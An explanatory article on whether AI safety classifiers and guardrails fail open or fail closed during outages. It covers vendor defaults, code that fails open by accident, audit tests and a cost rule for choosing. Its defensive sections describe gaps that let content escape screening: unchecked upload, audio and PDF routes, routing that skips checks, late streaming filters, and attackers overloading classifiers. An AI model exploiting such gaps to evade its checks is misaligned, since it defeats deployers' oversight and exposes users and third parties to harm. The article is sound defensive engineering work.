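# Fail-open and fail-closed safety controls, and who is liable for harm during an outage

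## What failing open and failing closed mean

A safety control is any part of a system meant to prevent harm, such as a filter, a spending limit, or an interlock that stops a machine when someone opens its guard. A control can crash, take too long to respond, or be switched off by a mistaken change to a setting. When that happens, a fail-open system carries on without the control, while a fail-closed system blocks whatever the control would have checked.

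Many AI services rely on a safety classifier, a model that checks whether an input, output or action is harmful. When the classifier goes down, the service either gives users unchecked answers (it fails open) or gives them no answers (it fails closed), depending on a design decision that someone made earlier or failed to make. Either outcome can hurt people. Several companies usually help provide the service, so an injury also raises the question of which of them is liable. The engineering problem is much older than AI, and most of its vocabulary comes from locks, pipes and circuits.

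### A door with no power

When the power goes out, an electric lock on an office door can fail open or fail closed. A lock that needs power to hold the door shut fails open, which means the door unlocks and anyone can walk in, including a burglar. One that needs power to release the door fails closed, so the door stays locked and could trap people inside if a fire caused the outage.

The door is a textbook case in research on how safety and security interact. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, compared fourteen modelling methods and tried to draw the door in each. Stripped down, the problem is two lines of logic:

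- trapped = fire AND locked
- burgled = burglar AND NOT locked

The same variable appears in both lines, with a NOT in front of it in one, so either setting removes one danger and leaves the other. So neither "open" nor "closed" means "safe". The safe state is the one in which a failed system does the least harm, and finding it requires judging how likely a fire and a burglary are and how bad each would be. A control that fails open also gives people a reason to break it. Kolb and colleagues, for example, mention attackers who trigger a fire alarm to release a lock.

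People do get trapped by doors that fail closed. In June 2026 a fire killed 15 people in a building in Lucknow, India, that housed a coaching centre. Preliminary findings reported in Banerjee's *One Staircase, Failed Biometric Gate* (2026) included a biometric entry gate that allegedly failed during the fire, a single staircase and a locked rooftop door. In IANS's *Door got locked due to biometric system, climbed down using electric wire* (2026), a survivor said the fingerprint reader had no electricity and the door would not open. The gate is unlikely to explain all the deaths, because people also had only one staircase and no way onto the roof. Car doors raise the same worry. After fatal crashes in which occupants or rescuers could not open Tesla's electronic doors, the US road safety regulator began considering a requirement for obvious mechanical releases, but Kovac's *Tesla's electronic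 doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* (2026) reported that any new standard could take years.

Most real locks avoid the dilemma because they work differently in each direction. According to iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022), the usual lock on a controlled door restricts only entry. The inside handle works mechanically, with or without power, so the door can fail closed to people arriving and still let everyone leave. Electromagnetic locks are an exception because they also affect exit, and building codes typically require them to release when the power fails.

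A designer can also make some parts of a system fail open and others fail closed. *In my Wish List, an Automated Tool for Fail-Secure Design Analysis* (2014) gives the example of a building whose office doors unlock in a power cut, so that staff can get out, while its document safes stay locked to protect their contents. Similarly, a bank's app can refuse new payments while a fraud check is down but still show customers their balance.

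### The same words in different trades

Locksmiths call a lock "fail-safe" if it opens when it fails, but many computer security people use the term for a mechanism that refuses access. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, records both meanings, calls them "opposing design alternatives", and says internet standards should not use the term without defining it. The US standards institute NIST has since adopted one of the two meanings. It defines a *fail safe* system as one that protects data, property and life when it fails, though the failure may still let an intruder in. NIST uses *fail secure* for a system that stays secure when it fails, though the failure may still damage something.

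| Term | What the system does after a failure | An electric lock in a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | Runs on without the failed control | Unlocks |
| Fail-closed | Blocks whatever the control would have checked | Stays locked |
| Fail-safe | Goes to its safe state, whichever that is (some security writers mean fail-secure) | Unlocks, if fire is the main worry |
| Fail-secure | Keeps intruders out, even at the price of other damage | Stays locked |
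| Fail-soft | Drops the affected non-essential functions and keeps the rest | Stops logging who enters, still opens for a badge |
| Fail-operational | Keeps performing the safety function, usually through redundancy | Works as before, on a battery |

The last row matters when no available failure state is acceptable. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its designers duplicate the parts it needs to keep flying. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022) uses a headlamp system as an example, with separate goals for failing operational, failing silent and failing safe. Only some designs can meet the fail-operational goal, which is useful because a headlamp that switches itself off on a dark road could leave the driver unable to see.

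"Fail-silent" is also easy to confuse with "silent failure". Engineers usually use "fail-silent" as praise for a part that, when faulty, stops sending output instead of sending wrong data to neighbouring parts. A silent failure is an unwanted outage that produces no error or alarm.

Valve and circuit engineers use "open" and "closed" for the physical position of a part. A cooling-line valve that fails open lets the water run, so the protection still works, but a classifier that fails open gives no protection. The words seem reversed in electrical work, since current flows through a closed circuit and stops at an open one. *What is the difference between fail-safe and fail-secure*, a help page from the company Alarm.com, pairs the lock that opens in a power cut with a "normally closed" circuit. Programmers borrowed the electricians' usage for the "circuit breaker", code that "opens" to stop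 sending requests to a service that keeps failing. If that service is a safety check, whether the system fails open depends on what the code does after the breaker opens.

### Why security people prefer refusal

Computer security has a standing preference for failing closed. The usual source for it is *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by the MIT researchers Saltzer and Schroeder, which lists eight design principles for protecting stored information. Under one of them, "fail-safe defaults", designers should deny access by default and define the conditions for granting it. The paper credits this principle to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

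They had two main reasons, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a university course. First, designers of a large system will not think carefully enough about everything in it, and it is safer to deny access by default to whatever they neglect. Second, a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse someone who should have access, which people notice quickly. A mistake in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let the wrong person in, and may go unnoticed in normal use.

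Strictly, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle is about defaults and design mistakes, but it extends naturally to a checking service that crashes. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, makes that extension. The entry is titled "Not Failing Securely", lists "Failing Open" as another name, and cites the 1975 paper. Its definition, as revised in October 2026, says a product has this weakness if its design falls back after an error to a less secure state than it could have chosen. MITRE attributes this to designers who want to "fail functional" and save on administration and support. In one of its examples, a network switch's address table overflows, as it may under attack. The switch then broadcasts traffic meant for one recipient, and an eavesdropper can pick it up.

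The argument about detection makes refusal the better mistake only if the person refused can complain and then wait. Someone behind a locked door in a fire can't wait. Even Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a review of the 1975 list, illustrates fail-safe defaults with a mixed case, a picture of a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but lets the people inside leave in an emergency.

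Safety engineers have no comparable general preference, because the harmless state differs from machine to machine. A train whose brake line splits should stop, so its brakes apply automatically when the air pressure drops. A hospital ventilator that stops, however, may kill the patient. Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, therefore defines the term as "capable of preserving safety in the case of failure" and notes that the safe conditions should be defined for the particular application.

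NIST's catalogue of security controls has similar blanks, even though it is a security document. In one entry, copied in myctrl.tools' *SC-24 Fail In Known State*, the organisation fills in the state its system should fail to. Another, copied in Open Security Architecture's *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures*, lists possible next steps ranging from doing nothing to shutting processes down.

### One request through an AI service

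Suppose a pharmacy chain has a chat assistant on its website, and a customer asks how many painkillers she can take alongside a cold remedy. Her message goes to software run by the pharmacy, which is the deployer, the company that builds a model into a service and offers it to users. The software adds instructions and sends the text to an input check, a safety classifier that returns a label or a score. If the score falls below a chosen threshold, the message goes on to the AI model, which often runs on servers that its developer (the company that made it) operates or rents. An output check screens the model's reply, and if the reply passes, the customer sees it. If the assistant can place orders, there may be another check between the model's decision and the order.

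Any of these companies may run the checks. The developer may have classifiers around its model that the pharmacy cannot see or switch off. The pharmacy may run its own classifiers or rent one from a separate vendor, which is then the developer of the control but not of the model. A single question about painkillers can pass through three companies' machines, and any of the connections can fail.

A working check gives one of two answers, allow or block. A broken check gives an error, a garbled message, or nothing at all until the software that called it stops waiting. Code in the calling software then has to turn that into allow or block, and people might not look for the decision there. That code may be a single line that tells the software to continue if no answer comes within two seconds. A vendor whose classifier runs as a separate service can't make the pharmacy's assistant fail closed,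 because a server that is down can't block anything. The pharmacy's programmers decide that in the code that calls the classifier. If the check instead sits in line, so that every message has to pass through it, a crash stops the traffic unless someone has built a bypass.

Failing closed can also come too late. Many services display a reply piece by piece as the model generates it. If the output check stops working halfway through, the customer has already seen the first half, and blocking withholds only the rest.

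### A dead classifier and a wrong one

"Fail-open" and "fail-closed" describe what happens when a classifier is unavailable. A classifier that runs but gives the wrong result is a separate problem, with remedies such as better training data, a different threshold, or more testing.

Suppose a classifier catches 95 of every 100 harmful messages. When it is working, five get through, and the developer can estimate that rate in advance by running the classifier on labelled examples. If the classifier goes down for an hour and the system fails open, all 100 get through. That is twenty times as many, and no accuracy test would have predicted it. If harmful messages arrive at a steady rate, the outage adds less than 3 per cent to the total missed over a 30-day month. That assumption is weak, though, because an attacker who notices or causes the outage will send as many harmful messages as possible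 while it lasts.

An outage is any period in which a safety control is not doing its job, whether or not anyone has noticed. This includes periods when a classifier is running correctly but somebody has left its blocking function switched off, so its results have no effect. It also includes periods when a bug upstream feeds the classifier blank text, which it labels harmless. Both are silent failures, because every request to the classifier still gets a normal-looking reply.

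### Two kinds of harm

An outage can do harm by letting something through or by stopping the service. If the pharmacy's output check fails open, the customer may read a dangerous dose that the check would have caught. If it fails closed, she gets an error message and may guess the dose. Nearly all the messages a fail-closed service blocks during an outage are harmless, because nearly all the messages people send are harmless. A clothes shop whose assistant fails closed loses some sales. For a service that people in crisis write to at night, giving no reply could easily do more harm than giving an unchecked one.

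Failing closed and failing open also often harm different people. A stopped service hurts its users and the deployer's income, while unchecked output can hurt someone who has never used the service, such as the target of a scam message that a model wrote for somebody else. The deployer also learns about a stopped service sooner, because customers complain within minutes, whereas it may take weeks for anyone to connect an injury with the hour when the check was down.

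## Finding out what a system does when its safety check fails

*Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, an engineer's July 2026 blog post on tianpan.co, claims that almost no team knows whether its safety check fails open or closed, because the behaviour comes from error-handling code that nobody thought of as a safety decision. This is one engineer's impression, not a survey finding, but the post gives a plausible example. The safety classifier in front of a model times out and some code turns the timeout into a refusal, so every user request fails for forty minutes, even though the model works normally all night.

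A team can audit its safety checks before an outage by listing them all, working out from the code what happens when each one fails, and then making each one fail in a test.

### List every check and every route

The list should start with routes, the ways text or actions can enter or leave the system. A customer-service assistant might have a chat box, a file upload, a voice line and a connection that lets it issue refunds. For each route, the auditor writes down which checks cover it, which company runs each check, and whose code receives the result. The list should also include controls that don't involve AI, such as a limit on the size of a refund.

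The auditor should also note whether each check blocks anything. Vendors usually call these checks "guardrails", and some ship them in a mode that only reports problems. The security company Mend publishes a guardrail library, a package of code that a deployer can build into its own software. According to Mend's *Enforcement*, the library reports a violation by default but doesn't stop the message. A very similar library from OpenAI blocks by default, according to OpenAI's *Tripwires*. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* covers Google's screening service, Model Armor, and the command it gives for switching the service on sets it to "inspect only". If a deployer needs a check to block but never changes a setting like that, violations get through from the first day, as they would if the check had failed open.

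### Trace each failure through the code

A check can fail in at least five ways:

- It doesn't answer in time (a timeout).
- It returns an error code.
- It returns an answer that the calling software can't interpret.
- Too many requests overload it, so it answers some and drops others.
- Nobody connected it to the route, so it never receives the message.

The auditor follows each failure through the code to the point where the system either delivers the message or blocks it. A programmer might call a classifier like this, in simplified code:

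```
function is_allowed(message):
    try:
        verdict = classifier.check(message, timeout = 2 seconds)
        if verdict == "harmful":
            return false
    catch any error:
        log("classifier error")
    return true
```

The `try` and `catch` lines form an exception handler. If something goes wrong inside the `try` block, the program jumps to `catch` instead of crashing. Programmers often write handlers like this so that a fault in one component doesn't bring down the rest. The programmer meant the last line to return `true` only for harmless messages. But after a timeout, the program adds a line to the log and then reaches that same last line, so the system fails open even though nobody decided that it should.

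The other failures also let content through, and some leave less evidence. Some network libraries raise an exception when they receive an error code, while others return it like any other reply. In the second case, the function treats the error message as the verdict and, because it isn't the word "harmful", returns `true` without writing to the log. A blank answer or "Harmful" with a capital H has the same result. Overload produces a mixture of timeouts and error codes. It is also likely to affect the classifier before the model because, according to tianpan.co, companies usually give the classifier much less capacity. If the upload route never calls `is_allowed`, none of this code runs there.

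A safer version makes someone choose:

```
function is_allowed(message):
    try:
        verdict = classifier.check(message, timeout = 2 seconds)
    catch any error:
        verdict = "none"
    if verdict == "harmless": return true
    if verdict == "harmful":  return false
    count("check failed")
    return ALLOW_WHEN_CHECK_FAILS
```

Here the program treats a message as harmless only if the classifier has labeled it harmless, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to define the conditions for granting access. The program handles every other result according to a named setting and adds it to a count that can trigger an alarm.

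*The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), a list widely followed by developers and published by the non-profit OWASP, has a new category in tenth place called "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions". It covers 24 types of weakness, including poor error handling, logical errors and failing open. The list draws on tests of more than 2.8 million applications and a survey of practitioners. It doesn't show how common failing open is by itself, and it concerns web applications in general rather than AI services.

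Finding out what a system does when its safety check fails requires reading the code, not just the design document. Park, Kim and Shim (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, describe a research system that screens programmers' prompts for passwords and confidential data before a coding assistant receives them. Their stated rule is to block on any error, including a network failure, an unknown verdict, no answer within 10 seconds, or a reply that isn't valid JSON (a standard data format). They reason that a leaked secret can't be recovered, while a false alarm only inconveniences a programmer.

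In the main test, however, 93 of the classifier's 927 replies were not valid JSON, and the software used a fallback method to extract a verdict from them instead of blocking the prompts. The fallback probably kept the system usable. The system wrongly blocked 17 of the test's 559 harmless prompts, or 3 per cent. If the malformed replies were spread evenly across the prompts, blocking all of them would have raised that figure to about 13 per cent. Still, an auditor who had read only the rule would have been wrong about how the system handled one prompt in ten.

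### What products do by default

When another company supplies the check, the auditor usually has to start with its manual.

Microsoft's content filter for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, "your request still completes without content filtering". The reply arrives with status code 200, which means success, so the deployer's exception handler doesn't run. The reply's `content_filter_results` field contains an error entry with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft tells deployers to check for this entry, and they can make the system fail closed by withholding any reply that has it.

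Code can easily miss an error showing that a safety check failed. In *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, a post on Microsoft's user forum, henry_coding101 (2025) described testing a blocklist for a Cantonese term for wrist-cutting. The blocklist stopped the term in users' messages, but a reply containing it came through with the "not filtered" error. The reply was harmless because the model had mistaken the term for one meaning clapping. The error was in a field called `content_filter_result`, while the field named in Microsoft's manual, `content_filter_results`, was present but empty. Code that checked only the documented field would have missed the error. This is a single post from January 2025, and Microsoft may have changed the format since.

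Google's cloud service for running its Gemini models also fails open. It skips Model Armor screening and continues if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. Google Cloud says this design is for high availability and warns that it can expose unscreened prompts and replies. Some mistakes do produce errors, though. A request fails, for instance, if it names a set of screening rules that doesn't exist in the region. A tester who misspelled the name of the rules might see that error and wrongly conclude that the system fails closed.

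A normal reply from Gemini also doesn't prove that the screening ran. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from the testing-tool maker Promptfoo, recommends using Google's logs to track skipped screenings. A deployer can also call Model Armor directly and get a response with a field showing whether the checks ran. Promptfoo advises treating a partial or failed run as indeterminate rather than clean.

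The OpenAI and Mend libraries both continue by default when a check can't run. OpenAI's *Quickstart* says that such a check counts as "not triggered", the same result as for a clean message. Mend's *Error handling* describes a similar default, but it adds a marker, `execution_failed`, that the deployer's code can look for. Both companies call this default "fail-safe", a term that many security people use for refusing access. A manager who hears that the chatbot runs in fail-safe mode could easily believe that it stops when a check can't run.

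Cisco gives the fullest reasons for failing open. Its DefenseClaw software checks the prompts and actions of coding agents, AI systems that write and run code. Cisco's *Fail modes* distinguishes between two failures of the gateway, the server that decides whether to allow an action:

- **The gateway is unreachable.** DefenseClaw lets the action proceed, because Cisco thinks disabling a developer's tool whenever a component restarts is worse than a brief gap in monitoring.
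- **The gateway gives a bad answer.** Cisco thinks this probably means that someone has misconfigured it, and notes that blocking would make the problem impossible to ignore. It nevertheless recommends letting the action proceed by default, with a warning and a log entry.

Each failure has its own setting, and changing one doesn't affect the other. For what it calls a "strict" production system with one customer, Cisco recommends blocking after a bad answer but letting everything through when the gateway is down. It recommends blocking in both cases only for regulated systems that serve several customers.

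DefenseClaw also has an older setting that defaults to "closed". It still appears in the configuration editor, but the scripts that enforce the checks ignore it. An auditor who read only the configuration file could record a fail-open system as fail-closed.

Some products block by default, including AISIX, a gateway from the company API7 that sits between a deployer's software and the AI models it uses. According to *Guardrail Behavior*, a page of its manual, AISIX now blocks what it could not check unless the deployer chooses otherwise. Before version 0.11.0, a check with no explicit setting let requests through when its backend was down. Earlier versions also ignored the "fail open" setting on simple keyword and personal-data checks, but newer ones obey it. Upgrading can therefore make an audit result out of date even if the deployer changes no settings. For example, a deployer who had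 turned on "fail open" when it had no effect could start letting through content that the gateway can't read.

A plug-in for Prisma AIRS, an AI security service from Palo Alto Networks, also blocks by default when a scan fails. Its documentation, cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide*, is on a personal GitHub account, so the default may not reflect Palo Alto's policy. The plug-in rejects any configuration that combines failing closed with a mode in which the AI model decides whether to request a scan. If the model skipped the scan during an outage, no scan would fail, so nothing would trigger the block.

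AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains when Amazon Bedrock Guardrails checks text, but not what happens if a check can't run. A deployer would have to ask Amazon or test the service to find out.

| Product | Default when the check can't run | What a deployer can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI filter (Microsoft) | Open, with an error entry in the reply | Withhold replies that have the entry |
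| Model Armor with Gemini (Google Cloud) | Open if unreachable, faulty or not in the region | Call Model Armor directly and check that it ran |
| Guardrails library (OpenAI) | Open; counts as "not triggered" | Turn on strict mode |
| Guardrails library (Mend) | Open, with a marker in the result | Turn on strict mode or look for the marker |
| DefenseClaw (Cisco) | Open for an unreachable gateway and for a bad answer | Change two separate settings |
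| AISIX gateway (*Guardrail Behavior*) | Closed; open before version 0.11.0 if not set | Set the choice explicitly for each check |
| Prisma AIRS plug-in (cdot65) | Closed | Keep the default, or choose open |
| PolicyGuard (Park and colleagues) | Closed after 10 seconds or an error, apart from some malformed replies | Adjust the timeout |
| Bedrock Guardrails (AWS) | Not specified in the streaming guide | Ask or test |

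### Routes the check never covers

A fail-closed setting doesn't block a message that never reaches the safety check. The AISIX gateway, for example, doesn't screen file uploads or downloads, whichever failure setting the deployer chooses. A sentence it would refuse in a chat message gets through in a file, and the usage records don't show that the file went unscreened. Google's built-in connection to Model Armor doesn't screen documents such as PDFs. Microsoft's filter doesn't cover audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. A component that links Kong's gateway to Amazon's guardrails checks only what users send, not the model's replies, unless the deployer changes a setting described in Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*.

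Routine changes can also leave some requests unchecked. In AISIX, a deployer can attach a check to one model and later add that model to a group, perhaps to share traffic among several models. *Guardrail Behavior* explains that requests addressed to the group then skip the check, even when that model answers them. If someone deletes a check's last attachment, the check stays enabled but inspects nothing. AISIX treats this as a valid state, though it logs one warning and its dashboard shows the check as "Not attached".

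A safety check can appear to be attached to a model and still do nothing. In *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, Klymok (2025) reported creating a filter, applying it to a model and failing to trigger any of its categories. The cause could have been a fault at Microsoft or a mistake by the user, but trying to trigger the filter exposed a problem that looking at the settings would not have.

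### Text that gets out before the verdict

When a service streams its reply, showing the text as the model writes it, whether the filter checks the text before or after the user sees it matters as much as whether the filter fails open or closed. By default, Microsoft's filter holds back each chunk of text until it has checked it. Deployers who want faster replies can choose an "asynchronous" filter, which runs while the user is already reading. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the warning then arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, which is enough space for a complete set of dangerous instructions. Microsoft suggests removing the flagged text from the screen, and warns that its copyright protection for customers may not cover material flagged late. AWS offers the same two modes and also checks first by default.

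With asynchronous checking, a fail-closed setting can only cut the reply short, and only if the software detects that no verdict is coming. Microsoft's asynchronous filter keeps reporting how much of the text it has checked, so a deployer could stop the display whenever the text gets more than 1,000 characters ahead of the checked portion.

A check on the user's message can also finish too late. OpenAI's library runs its "input" checks at the same time as the model, so the model may have read the message before the check finishes. That may be acceptable for a check that looks for attempts to trick the model, since the software can still discard the reply. But input checks are no use for keeping credit card numbers from the model. The library has an earlier "preflight" stage for that, which finishes before the model starts.

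For checks with adjustable limits, AISIX holds back up to 262,144 bytes of a streamed reply by default and blocks any reply that exceeds this. A deployer can set it to release the held text unchecked and skip the final check instead, but AISIX doesn't record this as a bypass, so someone relying on the bypass records would miss it.

### Make each check fail

The last step is to cause the failures on purpose, preferably in a copy of the system that no customer uses. Testers first need a message that the check always blocks when it is working and that the model would otherwise answer. Without one, they could mistake the model's own refusal for a block by the check. The message can be a harmless made-up phrase on the blocklist if the check is a keyword filter, or an example that the check reliably catches if it is a classifier.

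With everything working, the testers send this message down every route, which reveals any route where the check is missing or only reports. Then they replace the classifier with a dummy server that they control, and repeat the test for each kind of failure:

- **Timeout:** the dummy accepts the message and never answers.
- **Error code:** the dummy returns codes for a server fault, an expired password and too many requests, one at a time, because software may handle them differently.
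- **Bad answer:** the dummy reports success but sends a blank reply, a web page or an unknown verdict.
- **Overload:** the testers reconnect the real classifier and increase the traffic until it falls behind.

In each test, testers should send an ordinary message as well as one the safety check normally blocks. If the system blocks both, it has failed closed, and if it answers both, it has failed open.

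A deployer can't switch off a filter inside Microsoft's or Google's cloud, so it can test only how its own software responds when the filter fails. With Microsoft's filter, for example, testers can feed their software a saved reply containing the "not filtered" error and see whether the software would pass that reply on to a customer. They depend on the vendor's manual to learn what the filter itself does when it fails.

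For each test, testers should record what the user saw, whether the system took any action such as issuing a refund, and whether anyone received an alert. A log line alone is weak evidence that staff would notice a failure. tianpan.co recommends counting every bypass as an event that can trigger an alarm. Testers should also check why a message was blocked. AISIX labels a message "blocked" in its performance data whether the check found a violation or broke down, and only a separate error label distinguishes the two. Testers should repeat all the tests after each upgrade because defaults change.

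### A completed audit

Suppose a kitchen appliance shop has a chatbot that answers questions, reads uploaded receipts and issues refunds of up to £100. The shop rents its input classifier from a vendor, uses a model whose host supplies an output filter, and runs its own check to stop replies from revealing other customers' personal data. The audit might produce the table below. Three of the seven test results differed from what the team had expected from the code or manual: those for the uploaded receipts, the host's output filter and the personal-data check.

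| Check and route | Failure caused | Expected result | Actual result | Alert or record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier, chat | No answer | Open: the handler logs the error and continues | Open: the chatbot answered after 2 seconds | Log line, no alarm |
| Input classifier, chat | Unknown verdict | Open | Open: the chatbot answered at once | None |
| Input classifier, chat | Five times normal traffic | Open for some messages | Open for 4 in 10 messages | Log lines, no alarm |
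| Input classifier, uploaded receipts | None; test message only | Blocked | Not covered: nobody had connected the classifier | None |
| Host's output filter, chat | Saved reply with a "not filtered" error | Closed: the code withholds such replies | Open: the code looked in the wrong field | None |
| Personal-data check, streamed replies | No answer | Closed: the customer sees nothing | Partly closed: the customer saw 600 characters | Alarm after 1 minute |
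| Refund limit | Customer database unreachable | Closed | Closed: the chatbot passed the customer to staff | Alarm at once |

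## Choosing what each check should do when it fails

An audit like the appliance shop's records what each check does when it fails, but the shop still has to decide what each one should do. Most of the vendors compared above let traffic through by default. Designers have several reasons for that choice, each sound for some services and weak for others.

### Why designers keep the service running

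One reason is uptime. If a service can't answer without its safety classifier, it is down whenever either the model or the classifier is down. As AWS's *Availability* explains, engineers multiply the two figures. A model that works 99.9 per cent of the time, behind a classifier that also works 99.9 per cent of the time, gives 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8 per cent. Downtime in a 30-day month rises from about 43 minutes to about 86. (The multiplication assumes that the two fail independently. If they share a data centre and tend to go down together, the classifier costs less uptime than this.)

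The problem is worse for a service with a higher target. *The Calculus of Service Availability*, an article by Google engineers, uses the example of a service that aims to be available 99.99 per cent of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. Google's rule of thumb is that each component the service can't run without should have no more than a tenth of the service's downtime. Five components that meet this standard use up about half of the 53 minutes. A classifier that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, so a service that stopped whenever the classifier did would far exceed its limit. The article lists failing open as one way to cope with such a component.

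The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the definition of availability. AWS calls a service available when it "performs its agreed function successfully when required". If the deployer has promised a screened chatbot, an unscreened one isn't performing its agreed function, so the classifier's 43 minutes are still downtime, even though failing open keeps them out of the uptime figures.

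Designers also point out that nearly all the requests a fail-closed service refuses are harmless, but one harmful request might do more damage than all the refusals together. The share of harmful requests may also be higher during an outage. tianpan.co's *Build vs Buy for Guardrails* argues that guardrails tend to fail when traffic is unusual, and that unusual traffic often means abuse. The post gives no data, but this is plausible because someone sending thousands of automated requests can overload a classifier that has less capacity than the model behind it. An attacker may also gain from deliberately causing an outage. But expired passwords and faulty updates cause outages too, and these have little to do with who is using the service at the time.

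Another argument for failing open is that other layers often remain. The model may refuse a dangerous request by itself, and a second check may catch the reply. But these layers can be weaker than they look. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's trained refusals also fail open, because a prompt that disables only part of the refusal mechanism can make the model comply. Two AI checks may also miss the same messages. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that models from different companies can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods, which makes it hard to show that one is an independent check on another.

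The code between the layers can also stop them from working. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) describes an optional safety feature in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The feature asks a model whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. If the request fails, or the reply is empty or unreadable, the code returns an ordinary "allow". Two later checks would block the action if they received an error, but they receive the "allow" instead.

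A team can measure how much the other layers catch by switching the check off in a test copy of the system, sending harmful messages that the check normally stops, and counting how many now get a harmful answer. Some of these messages should be written to get past the other layers, or the test will overstate how much those layers catch.

Stopping a service can also hurt its users, as with the pharmacy customer who guesses a dose. Some users will look for another service. After a large internet outage in November 2025, Krebs on Security (2025) published a list of questions for affected companies, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved online services. An employee whose screened company chatbot goes down may paste a confidential document into an unscreened one instead. The harm from stopping depends on what alternatives users have. People who can't generate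 a birthday card will wait, and a deployer can reduce the harm to others by putting a phone number on the error page.

The last reason is more of an explanation than a justification. Companies measure lost service closely and often don't measure the harm that gets through. Many teams at Google work with an "error budget", the amount of failure that the service's target allows. A team that uses up its budget has to stop releasing most changes until the service recovers some of it. Under this kind of system, a classifier that fails closed uses up the budget within minutes, while one that fails open uses none of it unless somebody has decided to count unscreened replies as failures. A team can correct this by giving the check its own budget, for example by allowing 1 unscreened reply in 1,000 each month and treating anything above that as seriously as downtime.

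### A break-even rule

These reasons can be combined in a simple comparison. Suppose a check is down and a request arrives. Four quantities matter:

- *p* is the share of requests that are harmful.
- *r* is the share of those harmful requests that only this check would have stopped.
- *h* is the average harm, in money, that each of them does if it gets through.
- *c* is the cost of refusing a harmless request.

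If the service lets the request through, there is a probability *p* that it is harmful. Some harmful requests would be stopped by another layer, and some would have got past this check even when it was working. Only the share *r* does damage because the check is down, so the expected cost of letting a request through is *p* × *r* × *h*. If the service refuses the request, it loses something only when the request was harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c*. The cheaper choice is therefore:

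```
fail closed if   p × r × h  >  (1 − p) × c
```

Rearranging gives the break-even harm, the value of *h* at which the two choices cost the same:

```
break-even h  =  (1 − p) × c / (p × r)
```

Suppose a service gets 30 million requests a month and its check is down for 0.1 per cent of them, or 30,000 requests. Let *p* be 1 in 10,000, *r* be 0.8 and *c* be $0.05. On average, 3 of the 30,000 requests are harmful, and 2.4 of those do damage only because the check is down. Refusing all 30,000 costs about $1,500. Dividing $1,500 by 2.4 gives a break-even harm of $625. The service should fail open if a typical harmful request does less damage than that, and fail closed if it does more.

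The length of the outage and the number of requests determine how much money is at stake but not which choice is better, so they don't appear in the rule. The result is very sensitive to *p*, as the table shows for the same service.

| Share of requests that are harmful (*p*) | Harmful requests that pass in a month | Break-even harm | Choice if *h* is $100 | Choice if *h* is $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
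| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.024 | $62,500 | Open | Open |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.24 | $6,250 | Open | Closed |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.4 | $625 | Open | Closed |
| 1 in 1,000 | 24 | $62 | Closed | Closed |
| 1 in 100 | 240 | $6 | Closed | Closed |

*p* should be the share of requests that are harmful during outages, not the monthly average. If harmful requests are ten times as common while the check is down, the break-even harm in the example falls from $625 to $62. The cost of a refusal, *c*, matters just as much. For a service whose users may be in danger, *c* might average $5 rather than $0.05, which would raise the break-even harm from $625 to $62,500.

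A deployer should apply the rule to each route separately, because one service can contain very different risks. Suppose the service above also issues refunds, 1 refund request in 500 is fraudulent, a fraudulent refund loses $200, and making an honest customer wait until the next day costs $0.20 in goodwill. With *r* still at 0.8, letting a refund request through unchecked costs $0.32 on average, while refusing it costs about $0.20, so the refund check should fail closed. For an ordinary chat message, where *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *h* is $100, letting it through unchecked costs less than a cent on average, while refusing it costs $0.05, so the chat check should fail open.

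tianpan.co reaches a similar split without the formula. The post would fail closed on a check for manipulated prompts if the system can issue refunds or send emails. It would probably fail open, with a log entry and a later recheck, on a filter that removes obvious personal data from replies, because a few missed items in ten minutes are "annoying but recoverable". The designers of PolicyGuard chose to block, but they were protecting passwords and confidential company data, so their disagreement with the post is mostly about the size of *h*.

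### Where the rule breaks down

Many teams don't know *p*. Suppose reviewers read 30,000 randomly chosen requests and find nothing harmful. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true share of harmful requests could be as high as 3 in 30,000, or 1 in 10,000. The sample is consistent with both 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and the table gives very different answers for the two.

A team that can only give a range for *p* should average the possible values, weighted by their likelihood, rather than pick one in the middle. If *p* is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000, the average is about 1 in 2,000, because the higher value contributes nearly all of it. The break-even harm is then about $124. If the team instead used 1 in 10,000 as a compromise, it would get $625, which is five times too high, and would fail open in cases where failing closed would cost less.

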